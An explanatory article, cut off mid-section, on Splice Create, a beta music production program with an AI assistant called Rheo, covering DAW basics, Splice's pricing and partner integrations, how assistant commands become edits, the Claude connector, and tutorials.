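# Splice Create: a free music production program with an AI assistant

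## Music production software and Splice's sample library

Splice Create is a digital audio workstation (DAW), a program for recording, arranging, editing and mixing music on a computer. It also has an AI assistant that takes spoken and typed commands. The New York company Splice released it in November 2026 as a beta, a public version still under development. Splice came late to DAWs. For most of its history, it supplied short recordings to musicians who used other companies' DAWs. Splice Create gives users access to a catalogue of more than three million sounds, according to Synthtopia's *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library* (2026).

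### From an empty project to a finished file

A new project in a DAW is an empty timeline. Time runs from left to right, and the parts of the music are stacked in rows called tracks. Suppose a musician wants a two-minute song with drums, bass, guitar and a voice. She starts by setting the tempo, the speed of the beat, to 120 beats per minute. The DAW then draws a grid of beats and bars (groups of beats, four in most pop music) across the timeline, and whatever she adds can snap to it.

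Her drums come from a sample, a short recording made for use in new music. A sample can be a single sound, such as a snare hit, which producers call a one-shot, or a longer drum pattern. A pattern is a loop if its end joins up with its beginning so that it can repeat in time. Four bars at this tempo last eight seconds, so she lays fifteen copies of a four-bar drum loop end to end to get two minutes of drums.

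She enters the bass part by playing a keyboard or clicking notes into a grid with the mouse. Instead of recorded sound, the DAW stores MIDI, which is a set of instructions that give the pitch of each note, when it starts and stops, and how hard she struck the key. MIDI needs an instrument to turn it into sound. Here the instrument is a plug-in, a piece of software that runs inside the DAW and either produces or alters sound. Because the bass part consists of instructions, she can correct a wrong note or swap an electric bass for a synthesizer without playing anything again. She sings the vocal part into a microphone, and the DAW records the sound itself on a third track. She can then cut, move and repeat pieces of the recording, but changing the melody is much harder.

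The guitar is another loop, on a fourth track. She then arranges the song, removing the drums from the opening and holding the guitar back until the chorus. Next she mixes it, which means setting each track's volume and left-right position and adding effects. An equaliser plug-in can reduce the guitar's low notes where they cover the bass. A compressor evens out the loud and quiet words of the vocal, and reverb makes it sound as if she sang in a sizeable room. In practice, people go back and forth between these stages for days.

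The last step is to export the song. The DAW combines all the tracks, including their effects, into a single stereo file that any phone can play. Many musicians then master that file, which means making a final adjustment to its overall loudness and tone. The separate tracks remain only in the project, so a musician who finds the bass too loud has to change it there and export again.

### Why two loops must agree

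The drum loop and the guitar loop probably come from different people, who recorded them at different speeds. Suppose each loop is four bars long, with the drums at 120 beats per minute and the guitar at 126. The drum loop lasts 16 × 60/120 = 8 seconds, and the guitar loop 16 × 60/126 ≈ 7.6 seconds. If both start together, the guitar begins its second pass almost 0.4 seconds early, or about three quarters of a beat, and its third pass one and a half beats early. The five per cent difference in speed, hardly noticeable when the loops play separately, puts them badly out of time within seconds.

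Playing the guitar loop more slowly would fix its timing but also lower its pitch, as happens when a record plays too slowly. The pitch would drop by 0.84 of a semitone (the smallest step on a piano), putting the guitar out of tune with everything else. DAWs therefore use time-stretching, which changes the length of a recording without changing its pitch.

Loops that play together also need to fit in pitch. The key of a piece is the set of notes it mainly uses, usually seven of the twelve in an octave, and the one note that sounds like home. C major uses C, D, E, F, G, A and B. E major uses E, F♯, G♯, A, B, C♯ and D♯, so the two keys share only three notes. If a guitar loop in E major plays over a bass line in C major, a C♯ will eventually sound against a C, one semitone apart, which most listeners hear as a mistake. Transposing the guitar, which moves all its notes by the same distance,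 fixes this. Moving it down four semitones turns E major into C major and lowers each frequency to 2^(−4/12), or about 79 per cent, of its original value. Shifts this large can make a recording sound artificial, so it helps to start with a loop close to the right key.

Loops don't always need to be in the same key to work together. Most drum sounds have no clear pitch, so key matters little for them, and neighbouring keys such as C major and G major share six of their seven notes and often mix well. But two loops with the same tempo and key can still clash if their chords change at different times.

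### What Splice sells

Finding a loop that fits is slow in a large collection, and Splice's business depends on that. It sells subscription access to royalty-free samples. "Royalty-free" means that the musician pays for the sample but owes no share of what her song later earns. On its plans page, *Everything you need to finish your next release*, Splice promises that every sound is cleared for commercial use, that users own what they make, and that they keep their downloads after they cancel.

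Subscribers pay for sounds in credits. Any sample costs one credit, whether it is a single drum hit or a long vocal phrase, while a MIDI pattern or a preset (saved settings for a software instrument) costs up to three. According to Splice's help pages, the basic plan includes 100 credits a month and the Creator plan includes 200. The plans page lists the basic plan at $12.99 a month with yearly billing and Creator at $19.99, or about 13 and 10 cents per sample. When the service was new, MusicRadar's *Get samples on subscription with Splice Sounds* reported that $7.99 bought 100 credits and $13.99 bought 300, or roughly eight and five cents per sample. Sounds now cost more, but subscribers have about six times as many to choose from.

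Unused credits roll over to the next month. Subscribers who cancel have 28 days after their last billing period to resubscribe before their remaining credits expire. Subscribers can also pause a plan for up to two months without losing anything.

The licence is not exclusive, so any other subscriber can download the same loop. Splice's own company history, *The future of Music Creation Is here*, lists "The Middle" and "Dakiti" among the hits that contain its sounds. In an October 2024 letter, *Where creativity meets workflow*, Splice chief executive Kakul Srivastava wrote that customers like samples but want to avoid the ones other producers have already used. Splice first addressed this problem in July 2024 with Rare Finds, a search filter for sounds that few people have downloaded. It later added Variations, which uses AI to make new versions of a sample.

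### From project history to sound matching

Splice began as a tool for tracking changes to music projects and added its sample library later. Steve Martocci, a co-founder of the group messaging service GroupMe, and the software developer Matt Aimonetti started the company in 2013. A song in a DAW goes through dozens of saved versions, and two people working on the same one easily lose track of who changed what. Splice's web app, then in private beta, kept a complete timeline of each project's revisions. DJ TechTools (2013) compared it to GitHub, where programmers store successive versions of their code. The company had $2.75 million in venture capital at that point.

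Splice added its sample service, Splice Sounds, in 2015. It announced the service with more than 500,000 sounds from outside suppliers, chiefly the sample company Loopmasters. The selling point was that musicians could get sounds individually. Until then they had typically bought samples in packs, so someone who wanted one snare had to pay for the whole pack. Splice bought several sample and music companies over the next few years, and by 2018 the catalogue had passed two million sounds.

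At that size, the library became hard to search. Tags such as genre, tempo and key help only if the musician knows what to type. In 2019 Splice introduced Similar Sounds, which uses machine learning to compare the recordings themselves. A user who has found a snare that is almost right can search the whole catalogue for others that sound like it, whatever their tags (Splice, 2022).

Similarity is of limited use for building a song, though, because a bass line should go with the drums rather than resemble them. Ale Koretzky, who led Splice's AI work, said on the company's blog in 2023 that his team had moved on to asking what makes two sounds work well together, and that Splice's matching considered the sound of the whole combination, not just labels for key, chords and tempo. The first product of this work was CoSo (short for "complementary sounds"), a phone app released in May 2022. *Meet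 CoSo, Splice’s music creation surface for instant inspiration* (Shimazu, 2022) explains that the user picks a style, adds up to eight layers of loops, and swipes to replace any layer with another that fits. Splice calls such a set of matched loops a Stack.

### Create mode and Splice Create

In June 2023 Splice brought the same technology to its website under the name Create, now usually Create mode. The user chose one of twelve styles and received a handful of loops, originally in different keys and tempos, which the software had already brought into agreement. She could then replace layers and adjust their volume. Anyone could do this without paying, but only subscribers could take the result away. Splice offered them three ways to do so:

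- a project for the DAW Ableton Live, with the original samples and all the pitch, tempo and volume settings in place;
- new copies of the samples, already stretched and transposed, for use in any DAW;
- the untouched originals, for people who prefer to make the adjustments by hand.

According to the Splice newsfeed, Create mode drew on 1.4 million loops by October 2023, and paying users have been able to start a Stack from their own loop since June 2024. The June 2024 change may explain why Music Business Worldwide's *Splice acquires Spitfire Audio for a reported $50m* dates Create's launch to that month, a year late. Splice counts more than 28 million Stacks so far.

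Create mode and Splice Create are easily confused, and older articles about "Splice Create" or "Create" nearly always mean Create mode. Create mode is for sketching musical ideas. A Stack is a few bars of looping music, which the user exports to a DAW to turn into a full song. Splice Create, the November 2026 program, is itself a DAW, so the user can start and finish a song in it. Splice had once contrasted its approach with that of DAWs. In June 2023, Srivastava said that music creation starts with sounds and "it doesn't start with a blank DAW session".

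### Spitfire Audio and the size of the company

Splice announced on 28 April 2025 that it had bought Spitfire Audio, a British maker of sampled instruments whose recordings include the BBC Symphony Orchestra. A sampled instrument is a plug-in that contains recordings of a real instrument played at many pitches and levels of force. When a musician presses a key or the plug-in receives MIDI notes, it plays the matching recording. Splice did not disclose the price, but the Financial Times put it at about $50 million, according to Music Business Worldwide.

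Splice and Spitfire released their first joint product, a plug-in called INSTRUMENT, on 2 October 2025. It replaced Spitfire's free LABS series and launched with more than 1,200 presets. Several hundred presets are free, and the full collection costs $12.99 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After buying Spitfire Audio in reported $50m deal*. Splice calls INSTRUMENT its first virtual instrument, although subscribers already had Astra, a synthesizer plug-in. INSTRUMENT's terms are stricter than those for samples. After cancelling, a musician can still play back existing tracks that use the paid presets but cannot load those presets into new ones.

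The best available figures on Splice's size date from the sale in April 2025. Sources told the Financial Times that Splice had about 600,000 paying subscribers and more than $100 million in annual revenue. Splice's own announcement claimed a community of over ten million people and one million downloads a day, which is consistent with the nearly 350 million downloads it reported for 2024. That annual total works out to about 49 downloads per subscriber per month, half of what the cheapest regular plan allows, and the true average is lower if the total includes free sounds. Splice has not published a newer subscriber count.

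### Splice inside other companies' DAWs

To add a Splice sample to a project, musicians used to switch from their DAW to a browser or Splice's desktop app, search for a sound, listen to it, download it, and drag the file into the DAW. Splice had made this easier with Bridge, a plug-in that previews a sound in time and in key with the open project before the user spends a credit on it. Srivastava said in MusicRadar's *Studio One becomes the first DAW to integrate Splice* that producers commonly kept Splice open beside their DAW, and that the company began to ask how it could get closer.

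Splice's first partner was PreSonus, which is owned by the guitar maker Fender. On 9 October 2024, PreSonus released Studio One Pro 7, a version of its DAW with a panel for Splice's library. With the panel's Search with Sound feature, a musician can drop in a clip or select a passage of her song, and Splice returns samples that suit it in key, tempo and tone colour. Fender has since renamed the program Studio Pro, and the panel works in both versions.

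Avid also added Splice integration to Pro Tools, a standard program in professional recording studios, with version 2025.6 on 18 June 2025. Users with a free account get about 2,500 samples, and Sound On Sound's *Avid unveil Pro Tools 2025.6* lists the price of access to the whole library as $12.99 a month. Rodgers (2025), in *Pro Tools*, considered the free set large enough to be useful and thought the integration remedied an old weakness, since Pro Tools had never been good at managing sample collections. He noted that the Splice panel searches only Splice's online library, so musicians still need the older browser for their own recordings.

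Ableton Live was the third program to add Splice's library. A test version with Splice appeared in September 2025, and Ableton's *Live 12.3 is here* announced the finished release on 25 November, free for Live 12 owners. Users can play samples in sync and in key with their project from Live's ordinary file browser.

For these three DAWs, Splice also sells plans that replace monthly credits with a daily limit. Subscribers can license up to 100 new sounds a day, as many as the basic plan allows in a month, but only from inside the DAW their plan covers. The DAW itself costs extra.

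In April 2026 Splice released a beta of the Sounds Plugin, which makes the full library available inside any major DAW on Mac or Windows and comes with every regular plan. Splice still advised users of the three partner programs to stay with the built-in panels, which it said worked better. Both the plug-in and the panels required users to already have a DAW.

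## What Splice released in November 2026 and what is free

On 7 November 2026, Synthtopia reported that Splice had released a beta of Splice Create. The beta is a standalone macOS application, so a beginner needs a Mac but no other DAW. Splice also plans Windows and web versions, but Synthtopia gives no dates for them.

Until the web version arrives, the "Create" that Windows users find on Splice's website is the older Create mode, which runs in a browser, according to Splice's *Smarter tools. Smoother sessions*. Mac users may have to check their macOS version. Synthtopia doesn't give a minimum, but Splice's Sounds Plugin requires macOS 12 or later, which is a rough guide.

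The beta label matters more here than it did for Splice's earlier tests. Its search panel for Ableton Live went from test version to finished release in under three months in 2025. A DAW is a much larger program, and it also saves the user's projects, so a fault can destroy a song instead of just wasting a few minutes.

Synthtopia's article is a news item that lists features and includes no account of using the program. It is good evidence of what Splice has announced but provides little evidence of how well any of it works.

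### What the program contains

The sample library is built into the program, so the user can search it without opening a browser or a second app. AI-assisted search can suggest samples that fit the tempo, key and harmony of the open project.

Splice Create includes the instruments from INSTRUMENT, Splice's sampled-instrument plug-in, for parts that users play or write themselves. According to Music Business Worldwide, the sounds include composer Philip Glass's piano in his Manhattan home and drum parts that Abe Laboriel Jr. played in a Los Angeles studio. The orchestral sounds come from sessions at Maida Vale in London.

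Splice Create also loads other companies' plug-ins in the VST format, which most makers of software instruments and effects support. Musicians can therefore use VST plug-ins they have already bought. Synthtopia does not mention Audio Units, Apple's plug-in format. GarageBand and Logic Pro load only Audio Units, so musicians coming from either may first have to install the VST versions of their plug-ins, which most makers also supply.

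Editing and mixing get the least detail. Synthtopia mentions editing arrangements, applying effects and grouping drum tracks (controlling them together, so that the whole kit gets louder or quieter at once). It doesn't list the effects or give a maximum number of tracks. It also doesn't mention recording from a microphone, which a singer would need. A DAW that couldn't record would be very unusual, so the article probably just left it out.

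Half of its twelve entries concern AI. They cover the assistant, Rheo, and its voice and text commands; stem separation (splitting a finished recording into parts such as vocals and drums); turning recorded audio into MIDI; making variations of samples; and generating drum patterns, melodies, basslines and chords as MIDI. Another entry covers Point Mode, the program's interactive tutorials.

### What "free" covers

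The only price Synthtopia reports is an introductory $9.99 a month for Create Pro. The name suggests that there is also a free tier, and Splice already offers INSTRUMENT in free and paid tiers. Synthtopia doesn't describe a free tier or say what Pro adds, how long the introductory price lasts, or what Splice will charge afterwards.

On 6 November, the same week, Splice's competitor Tracktion updated Waveform Free, its free DAW. Sonicstate's *Tracktion Updates Waveform Free* (2026) quotes the company's promise of unlimited audio and MIDI tracks, support for third-party plug-ins and no trial period. Waveform's AI assistant can also measure a mix and identify which tracks and frequencies make it sound muddy. It is still unclear whether any of this is true of Splice Create's free level, or whether that level includes audio export. Splice probably also limits how many commands a free user can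 give Rheo, because if the assistant runs on remote servers, as most do, every command costs Splice money.

Synthtopia describes the program as having "integrated access" to Splice's catalogue of sounds, but Splice does not use "access" to mean free downloads. Its plans page promises "full access" to the library with both main subscriptions, and Splice still charges a credit for every sample. Free account holders can search the catalogue, listen to samples and presets, and build Stacks in Create mode, according to Splice's help pages. New monthly subscribers do not get a free trial.

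According to Splice's *Find the right sound*, the Sounds Plugin also requires a subscription only to license sounds or create Variations. If Splice Create works the same way, a free user could try any loop but would have to subscribe before using it in a finished song.

There is good reason to expect something more generous, because Splice already gives sounds away inside other companies' DAWs. According to Splice, anyone who owns Fender's Studio Pro and opens a free Splice account gets thousands of selected sounds. In Ableton Live, a filter labelled "Included" shows the samples that a free account can license. Splice describes these as royalty-free, like the rest of its catalogue. It would be odd for Splice to offer less in its own program than in Ableton's, though Synthtopia mentions no free selection.

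It is harder to guess whether Create Pro includes samples, because Splice's other prices support both answers. The basic sample plan and INSTRUMENT each cost $12.99 a month. If Create Pro included everything in both for $9.99, Splice would be undercutting their combined price by more than half. But its plans for the partner DAWs already offer up to 100 sounds a day for $12.99 a month, and Create Pro could be a similar plan for three dollars less.

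Splice says its $19.99 Creator plan includes unmetered use of the library panels in Studio One and Pro Tools, where subscribers on the basic plan spend credits. If Splice treats Create Pro the same way, Creator subscribers might get some or all of it at no extra charge. The October 2026 version of Splice's plans page doesn't cover this because it predates the program.

INSTRUMENT's free tier has about 500 presets. Splice occasionally makes some of the paid ones free for a limited period, and users keep the ones they collected afterward. Everything else requires a subscription that includes INSTRUMENT. Splice does not accept credits inside INSTRUMENT and has no plans to.

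A beginner who pays nothing should check whether she may sell her music. For the older Create mode, Splice's *Do I own the music I make with Create* restricts Stacks by free users to promotional, non-commercial use, and it counts anyone without an active subscription as a free user. Releasing a song on a streaming service is a commercial use. Paying subscribers get a permanent licence for the sounds in their Stacks. There is no evidence that the restriction on free users applies to Splice Create, but the two products share a name and a catalogue. The free samples in Ableton Live come with better terms.

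### A beginner's first month

The musician with the two-minute song could probably finish it without paying, provided that the free level lets her record and export. She can use a free INSTRUMENT preset for the bass and sing the vocal herself. She can't get the drum and guitar loops, because each requires a credit and a free account has none. Instead, she could write the drum part in MIDI and play it with a free drum instrument, and ask a friend who plays guitar to replace the guitar loop.

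Create Pro costs $9.99, which may be all she has to pay if it includes samples. If it doesn't, the cheapest way to get the two credits her song needs is the Creator plan, which costs $4.99 for the first month. She would then have 200 credits, and she could cancel before the second month and keep both loops. The table shows what each combination costs before taxes if Pro includes no samples and stays at its introductory price.

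| What she pays for | First month | Second month | Samples and presets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | Previews, about 500 INSTRUMENT presets |
| Creator | $4.99 | $19.99 | 200 credits a month, all INSTRUMENT presets |
| Create Pro | $9.99 | $9.99 | Same as paying nothing |
| Create Pro and Creator | $14.98 | $29.98 | 200 credits a month, all INSTRUMENT presets |
| Create Pro and the basic plan | $22.98 | $22.98 | 100 credits a month, about 500 INSTRUMENT presets |

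Creator, the better sample plan, costs less in total than the basic plan for the first two months. After two months, Creator has cost $24.98 and the basic plan $25.98. The basic plan's total is lower from the third month, when it reaches $38.97 and Creator's reaches $44.97.

The help pages give $12.99 as the basic plan's monthly price, but the plans page ties that price to yearly billing, which would normally mean paying $155.88 at once. The plans page is not always accurate. In October 2026 it still described the Ableton panel as a beta, eleven months after the finished version came out. A beginner should check the total on the payment screen before agreeing to it.

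### Taking a project to another DAW

Synthtopia reports that users can export projects as audio and continue in another program, which is useful if they outgrow Splice Create or work with someone who uses a different DAW. It mentions no other export format, and "audio" could mean either a single mixed file or a separate file for each track.

It might mean a stereo file with all four tracks mixed together. In another DAW, our musician could cut that file up or add a new part over it, but she could not turn down the bass. Or it might mean one file per track. If all four files start at the first beat, she can line them up in the other DAW and mix them from scratch.

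Even then the bass would be a recording, so she couldn't correct it or change its instrument as easily as she could with MIDI. If she wanted the song at 124 beats per minute instead of 120, the new DAW would have to stretch every file. Any reverb or compression that Splice Create had written into the exported files would be permanent.

MIDI export would solve most of this for the bass. INSTRUMENT also runs as a plug-in in other DAWs, so she could rebuild the part exactly from the MIDI notes and the preset name. Synthtopia describes the AI tools' results as editable audio and MIDI, but that refers to editing inside Splice Create, so she still doesn't know whether she can export the notes.

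The most complete solution is a project file that another DAW can open. Bitwig and PreSonus published an open format for this, DAWproject, in 2023, and several DAWs now support it. Splice has done something similar on a smaller scale. Its phone app CoSo could export a Stack to Ableton Live in November 2022, and Splice added export to Studio One in September 2023, according to its newsfeed. Splice says the current mobile app can export to either DAW with key and tempo settings intact, or export a plain stereo mix. But a Stack has at most eight loops and no third-party plug-ins. A full project is harder to translate because effects in one DAW rarely have an exact counterpart in another.

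So Splice knows how to build this kind of export and has reason to, but there is no evidence yet that Splice Create has it. Anyone with a Mac can check in a few minutes by making a short project with one loop and one MIDI part and trying to open it in another music program. This is worth doing before starting a long project.

The sounds are less of a worry because, under Splice's regular plans, each sample a subscriber downloads is an ordinary audio file on her computer that any DAW can use. Paid INSTRUMENT presets are riskier. If she deletes them, she can't download them again after she cancels, so tracks that use them could be silent on a new computer. She can avoid this by exporting those tracks as audio before the subscription ends. Synthtopia also doesn't cover what happens to a Splice Create project when Create Pro lapses.

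### Why Splice wants its own DAW

Splice makes its money from people who buy sounds, but fewer than 6% of its community were paying subscribers, according to the April 2025 figures. Some of the others presumably have no DAW in which to use samples. Giving them one with Splice's catalogue built in would let the company promote a subscription whenever they search for a sound.

The sound subscriptions may matter more than the Pro fee. If Splice Create brought in 100,000 new customers, a sixth of the subscriber count in April 2025, they would pay about $12 million a year for Create Pro at $9.99 a month, or about $15.6 million for the basic sample plan at $12.99. Either would be a useful addition to Splice's revenue, which was already more than $100 million. A customer who bought both would pay Splice more than twice as much as one who bought only Pro. How much Splice would keep after paying for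 servers and sounds is unknown.

Splice Create looks like the full version of a plan that Srivastava, Splice's chief executive, described in 2023. She compared the company's approach to Canva, the online design program, which she said "isn't about making a dumbed-down Photoshop". Canva started with templates so its users never faced an empty page, and Splice could do the same with sounds.

Free music production programs are already common. GarageBand is free on the Mac, the only platform Splice Create runs on so far, and Waveform Free has no track limit. Splice's catalogue is also available outside Splice Create, because the company has spent two years adding it to other companies' software. The reasons to choose Splice Create are therefore the assistant, the tutorials and the convenience of having everything in one program.

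Splice's partners are now also its competitors. In her October 2024 letter, Srivastava wrote that putting Splice inside a DAW "felt like the natural step" and that the company had looked for a partner who shared its vision. It partnered with PreSonus and Fender, then with Avid and Ableton. All of them sell DAWs, and they may never make a sale to a beginner who settles into Splice Create.

The risk falls more on Splice's partners than on Splice. If a Studio Pro user moves to Splice Create, Fender loses a customer, while Splice can keep selling her sounds and may also sell her a Pro subscription. A partner could remove the Splice panel, but its users would lose the free samples and search tools, and those who wanted Splice enough could install the Sounds Plugin. Removing it would also hurt Splice, because the panel reaches customers whom Splice Create probably won't, such as professional studios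 that run on Pro Tools and are unlikely to switch to a Mac-only beta.

Before the release, Splice was still encouraging users of the three partner DAWs to use the built-in panels, with a changing selection of free sounds as an added incentive. The contracts for those panels are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long they run or whether they restrict what Splice may offer in its own DAW.

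## How the assistant carries out commands and how it teaches

Rheo, Splice Create's assistant, takes requests in ordinary language to find sounds, group drum tracks, apply effects and handle repetitive work, according to Synthtopia. It also gives advice on choosing sounds, production techniques and using the DAW. Synthtopia calls this help "context-aware", which normally means the assistant can use information about the open project. If so, a musician who asks why her chorus sounds thin should get an answer about that chorus rather than general advice, though Synthtopia gives no example.

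Rheo may have grown out of Soundcheck, a beta programme that Splice announced in September 2025 and that included experimental AI tools. Splice's *The future of music is ours for the making*, as it stood in June 2026, listed a "Creative Assistant" that offered "instant creative and technical guidance". That description covers only advice, whereas Rheo can also change the project.

Fender's Studio Assistant answers questions by searching the program's documentation, according to Sound On Sound, so the user can still decide not to follow a wrong answer. When Rheo makes a wrong edit, however, the song has already changed, and the user may not notice until later.

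### How much of a track it can make

Splice writes that its tools require the user to be "an active participant, not a passenger". Synthtopia reports that the program should help producers develop their skills "rather than simply generating finished tracks".

The listed features can do more than these statements suggest. For the two-minute song with drums, bass, guitar and a voice, the program's MIDI tools can generate a drum pattern and a bassline, and its instruments can play both. AI-assisted search can suggest a guitar loop in the right key, and Rheo can add the effects. The musician has to supply only the vocal. If she wanted an instrumental, she could get every part by making requests and choosing among the results.

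The user would still have to arrange the parts into a song, deciding when the drums stop and what changes in the second chorus. Synthtopia reports no command that arranges a whole song. It also lists the MIDI generators separately from Rheo, so it is unclear whether Rheo can operate them or the user has to open them.

The technology could probably do all of this from a single command, because a language model that can use a pattern generator, a sample search and a set of effects can work through a long request one step at a time. If Rheo will not make a complete track, Splice probably chose that limit.

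On current evidence, Rheo can help supply or process almost every part of a track, but nobody has reported it making a finished one from a single instruction. A song generator makes finished audio from a text description or a recording, while Splice Create's AI tools make audio and MIDI that the user can edit, for example by deleting the bassline and keeping the drums.

### From a spoken request to an edit

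Simple voice control needs very little AI, because the software only has to recognise a few phrases. For example, Universal Audio's free DAW, LUNA, lets musicians start and stop recording from across the room with "Hey Luna" commands, according to Sound On Sound. A request such as "Group the drums and add reverb to the snare" is much harder to interpret, because people can word it in many ways and its meaning depends on the project.

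Splice does not appear to have published a technical description of Rheo. Most assistants that edit projects work in roughly the same way, though, and the request about the drums shows how. Suppose the musician has replaced her drum loop with separate drum sounds, so that her project now has six tracks:

| Track | Name | What is on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kick | Splice one-shots |
| 2 | Snare | Splice one-shots |
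| 3 | Audio 3 | A hi-hat she recorded herself |
| 4 | Bass | MIDI and a software instrument |
| 5 | Guitar | A Splice loop |
| 6 | Vocal | Her singing |

A speech recognition model converts the user's speech into text. If the song is playing while the user talks, the model may confuse the song's vocal with the user's voice. Production terms can also be hard to tell apart. "Reverb" and "reverse" sound alike, and a DAW can add reverb to a snare or reverse it.

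She can catch such a mistake if the program shows her the text before it acts, but not every program does. In FlowState's *voice commands*, a guide to a small DAW that runs in a browser, the user speaks and sees an indicator while the software processes the command, which it then carries out automatically. A user who doesn't see the text beforehand discovers a misheard word from its effect on her song, a problem she can avoid by typing the request.

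**The model reads the project.** The text goes to a language model, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. The model usually gets a written description of the project, much like the table above, rather than the audio. The description might also include the tempo, the effects already in use and the track she has selected. The model can identify tracks 1 and 2 as drums from their names.

The assistant could easily leave track 3 out of the group, because a model given only track names couldn't tell that "Audio 3" is a hi-hat. Splice Create could do better with sounds from Splice's own catalogue, which are already tagged. A hi-hat recorded at home has no tags, so the program would have to analyse the audio or ask her. If the project had two snares, the assistant should also ask which one she meant, though many assistants guess.

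Developers give the model a fixed list of operations, each with a name, a short description and settings to fill in. The model chooses an operation and outputs its name and settings, and ordinary software then carries it out. Here the model needs two operations, one that creates a group and one that adds an effect to a track.

The fixed list of operations is a safeguard, because the model can't delete a project if no operation deletes projects. It also limits what the assistant can do. When a request needs an operation that isn't on the list, a good assistant says so instead of using the closest one or reporting success without having done anything.

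The model can also pick the right operation but apply it in the wrong place. Her request mentions both the drums and the snare, so the model might put the reverb on the whole drum group. The kick drum would then get reverb too, which blurs the low end of the mix.

Melosurf, a voice assistant for Ableton Live, shows what such a system can do. Its creator has said little about how it works beyond describing it as a website inside a Live add-on. It carries out commands through Live's API, the set of functions that Live makes available to other software. In a demonstration that MusicRadar's *Is this the future of the DAW?* describes, Melosurf opened one of Live's synthesizers and adjusted its waveform, envelopes and filter to make a plucked lead sound. It also told the user that a part felt stiff because its notes landed exactly with the kick, and suggested syncopation.

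An outside developer can use only the functions that Ableton exposes. Splice makes both the assistant and the DAW, so it could give Rheo access to everything the program does. Whether it has done so is unknown.

The musician asked for reverb but didn't say how much, so the model has to choose the settings, including the decay time, which is how long the reverb takes to fade by 60 decibels. In a typical pop beat, the snare sounds on the second and fourth beats, or once a second at 120 beats per minute. With a decay time of 2.5 seconds, the reverb has faded by only 24 decibels when the next snare sounds, so the reverb from successive hits builds up and blurs the drums. With a decay time of 0.8 seconds, it has faded by 75 decibels and is practically silent.

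Both are valid settings, so the software cannot detect a mistake. The longer one might be what she wants if the song is meant to sound dreamy. The assistant should start with a moderate amount and tell her which control to turn, but she still has to listen and decide.

**The DAW makes the edits.** It checks that the tracks exist and that each value is within range, then creates the group, adds the reverb and records both changes in its undo history. Synthtopia doesn't describe how undo works for Rheo's commands.

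If the DAW records the two changes separately, pressing undo once removes the reverb and leaves the group. If she notices the problem twenty edits later, undoing that far would also erase her own work, so she needs to know where to find the reverb and remove it by hand. Undo can't reverse some actions at all. For example, taking a sample off the timeline probably won't return the credit she spent on it.

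Small error rates add up over these five steps. If each step works 97 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole request works about 86 per cent of the time (0.97^5), and roughly one request in seven goes wrong. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published an error rate for Rheo. Even a company with Apple's resources can struggle with such a feature. In *Logic Pro 13 gets touch right, but stumbles on "intelligent assistant"*, Kirn (2026) judged Apple's assistant the weaker of that release's two main upgrades.

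### The Splice connector for Claude

Splice has published a list of operations for another assistant. In the first half of 2026 Splice announced support for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Its connector lets users of Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, work with Splice's catalogue from a chat window. Splice lists five tools:

- `describe_a_sound`, a beta feature that searches the catalogue from a description in ordinary language
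- `create_stack`, which builds a Stack of matched loops
- `prompt_to_stack`, which, judging by its name, builds a Stack from a written request
- `share_stack`
- `download_asset`

If the musician asks Claude for a short, dry snare to suit a slow soul song, Claude has to choose the `describe_a_sound` tool and pass on a description. Splice's software then searches the catalogue and sends back the results. Claude can therefore request a sound without any information about the three million in the catalogue, and the search only has to process the description, not the rest of the conversation. If the result is poor, Claude may have passed on a poor description, or the search may have handled a good one badly.

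If she then asks Claude to group her drums, Claude can explain how, but she has to make the group herself because none of the connector's five tools edits a DAW project. Rheo must therefore have operations that the connector lacks, at least for grouping tracks and applying effects. Rheo may share the connector's search tools, though Splice doesn't appear to have said so.

A list of tools like this can also change. Splice plans to add more, and Anthropic warns that it cannot verify that connectors will work as intended or stay the same. With Rheo, one company controls both the assistant and the tools, which should make changes easier to test, but the same instruction could still produce a different result after an update.

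### Which model runs Rheo, and where

Splice does not appear to have said which language model runs Rheo or where the program turns speech into text. The connector does not show which model Rheo uses, because MCP works with models from many companies and a business can offer a connector for Claude while using a different model in its own products.

The software could do all of this on the user's Mac, since recent Macs can transcribe speech and run small language models. Larger models tend to be better at long or vague requests, but they usually run on remote servers. If the software uses a remote model, it would have to send at least the text of each request and some description of the project. If the servers also transcribe speech, it would have to send recordings of the user's voice too.

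Someone writing songs for herself may not care, but a producer working on another artist's unreleased album might have agreed to keep even the song titles confidential, and should check before using the assistant.

Anyone with the beta can test whether Rheo works offline by turning off the internet connection and asking it aloud to group two tracks, which shouldn't require the catalogue. If the request works, the Mac can handle both the speech and the language model. If it fails, some part of the system needs a connection, possibly just a login check, but the test won't show which.

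### Point Mode

Point Mode teaches the user instead of carrying out commands. Its tutorials guide the user through the program step by step, demonstrate production techniques and explain different ways of working, according to Synthtopia. Isotonik Studios' *AI, BeatSpark & Ableton Extensions* describes BeatSpark, a similar product from another developer, as an interactive, step-by-step learning tool built inside Ableton.

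The musician gets reverb on her snare by asking Rheo for it. A tutorial would typically have her select the snare track, open the list of effects, choose a reverb, play the song and turn the controls until she likes the result. This might take two minutes instead of ten seconds, but afterwards she knows where the reverb is and has heard what its controls do. She can use most of that knowledge in any other DAW, because reverb works much the same way everywhere, even if the menus differ.

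It is unclear from Synthtopia's short description whether Point Mode waits for the user to click each control or moves through the steps while she watches, and whether it uses her own song or a prepared example. It is also unclear whether people wrote the lessons in advance or AI generates them as needed. A prepared lesson is more likely to be correct, but a generated one could address her exact problem.

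The most useful link would be between Point Mode and Rheo. A user who asked for reverb could then choose to have it added or to be shown how to add it. Synthtopia does not mention this option.

Research on older software gives some idea of what to expect from tutorials like these. In *Stencils-Based Tutorials*, Kelleher and Pausch (2005) tested a system for Alice, a program that teaches beginners to code. The system covered the screen with a translucent layer that had holes over the controls the learner needed and blocked the others. People using it finished the tutorial 26 per cent faster than people following the same tutorial on paper, made fewer errors and needed less help, but the two groups learned about the same amount. Making a tutorial easier to finish may still matter a great deal to beginners who would otherwise give up.

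### Does AI help people learn?

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest well-known experiment on this question, with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised with the help available to their class, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

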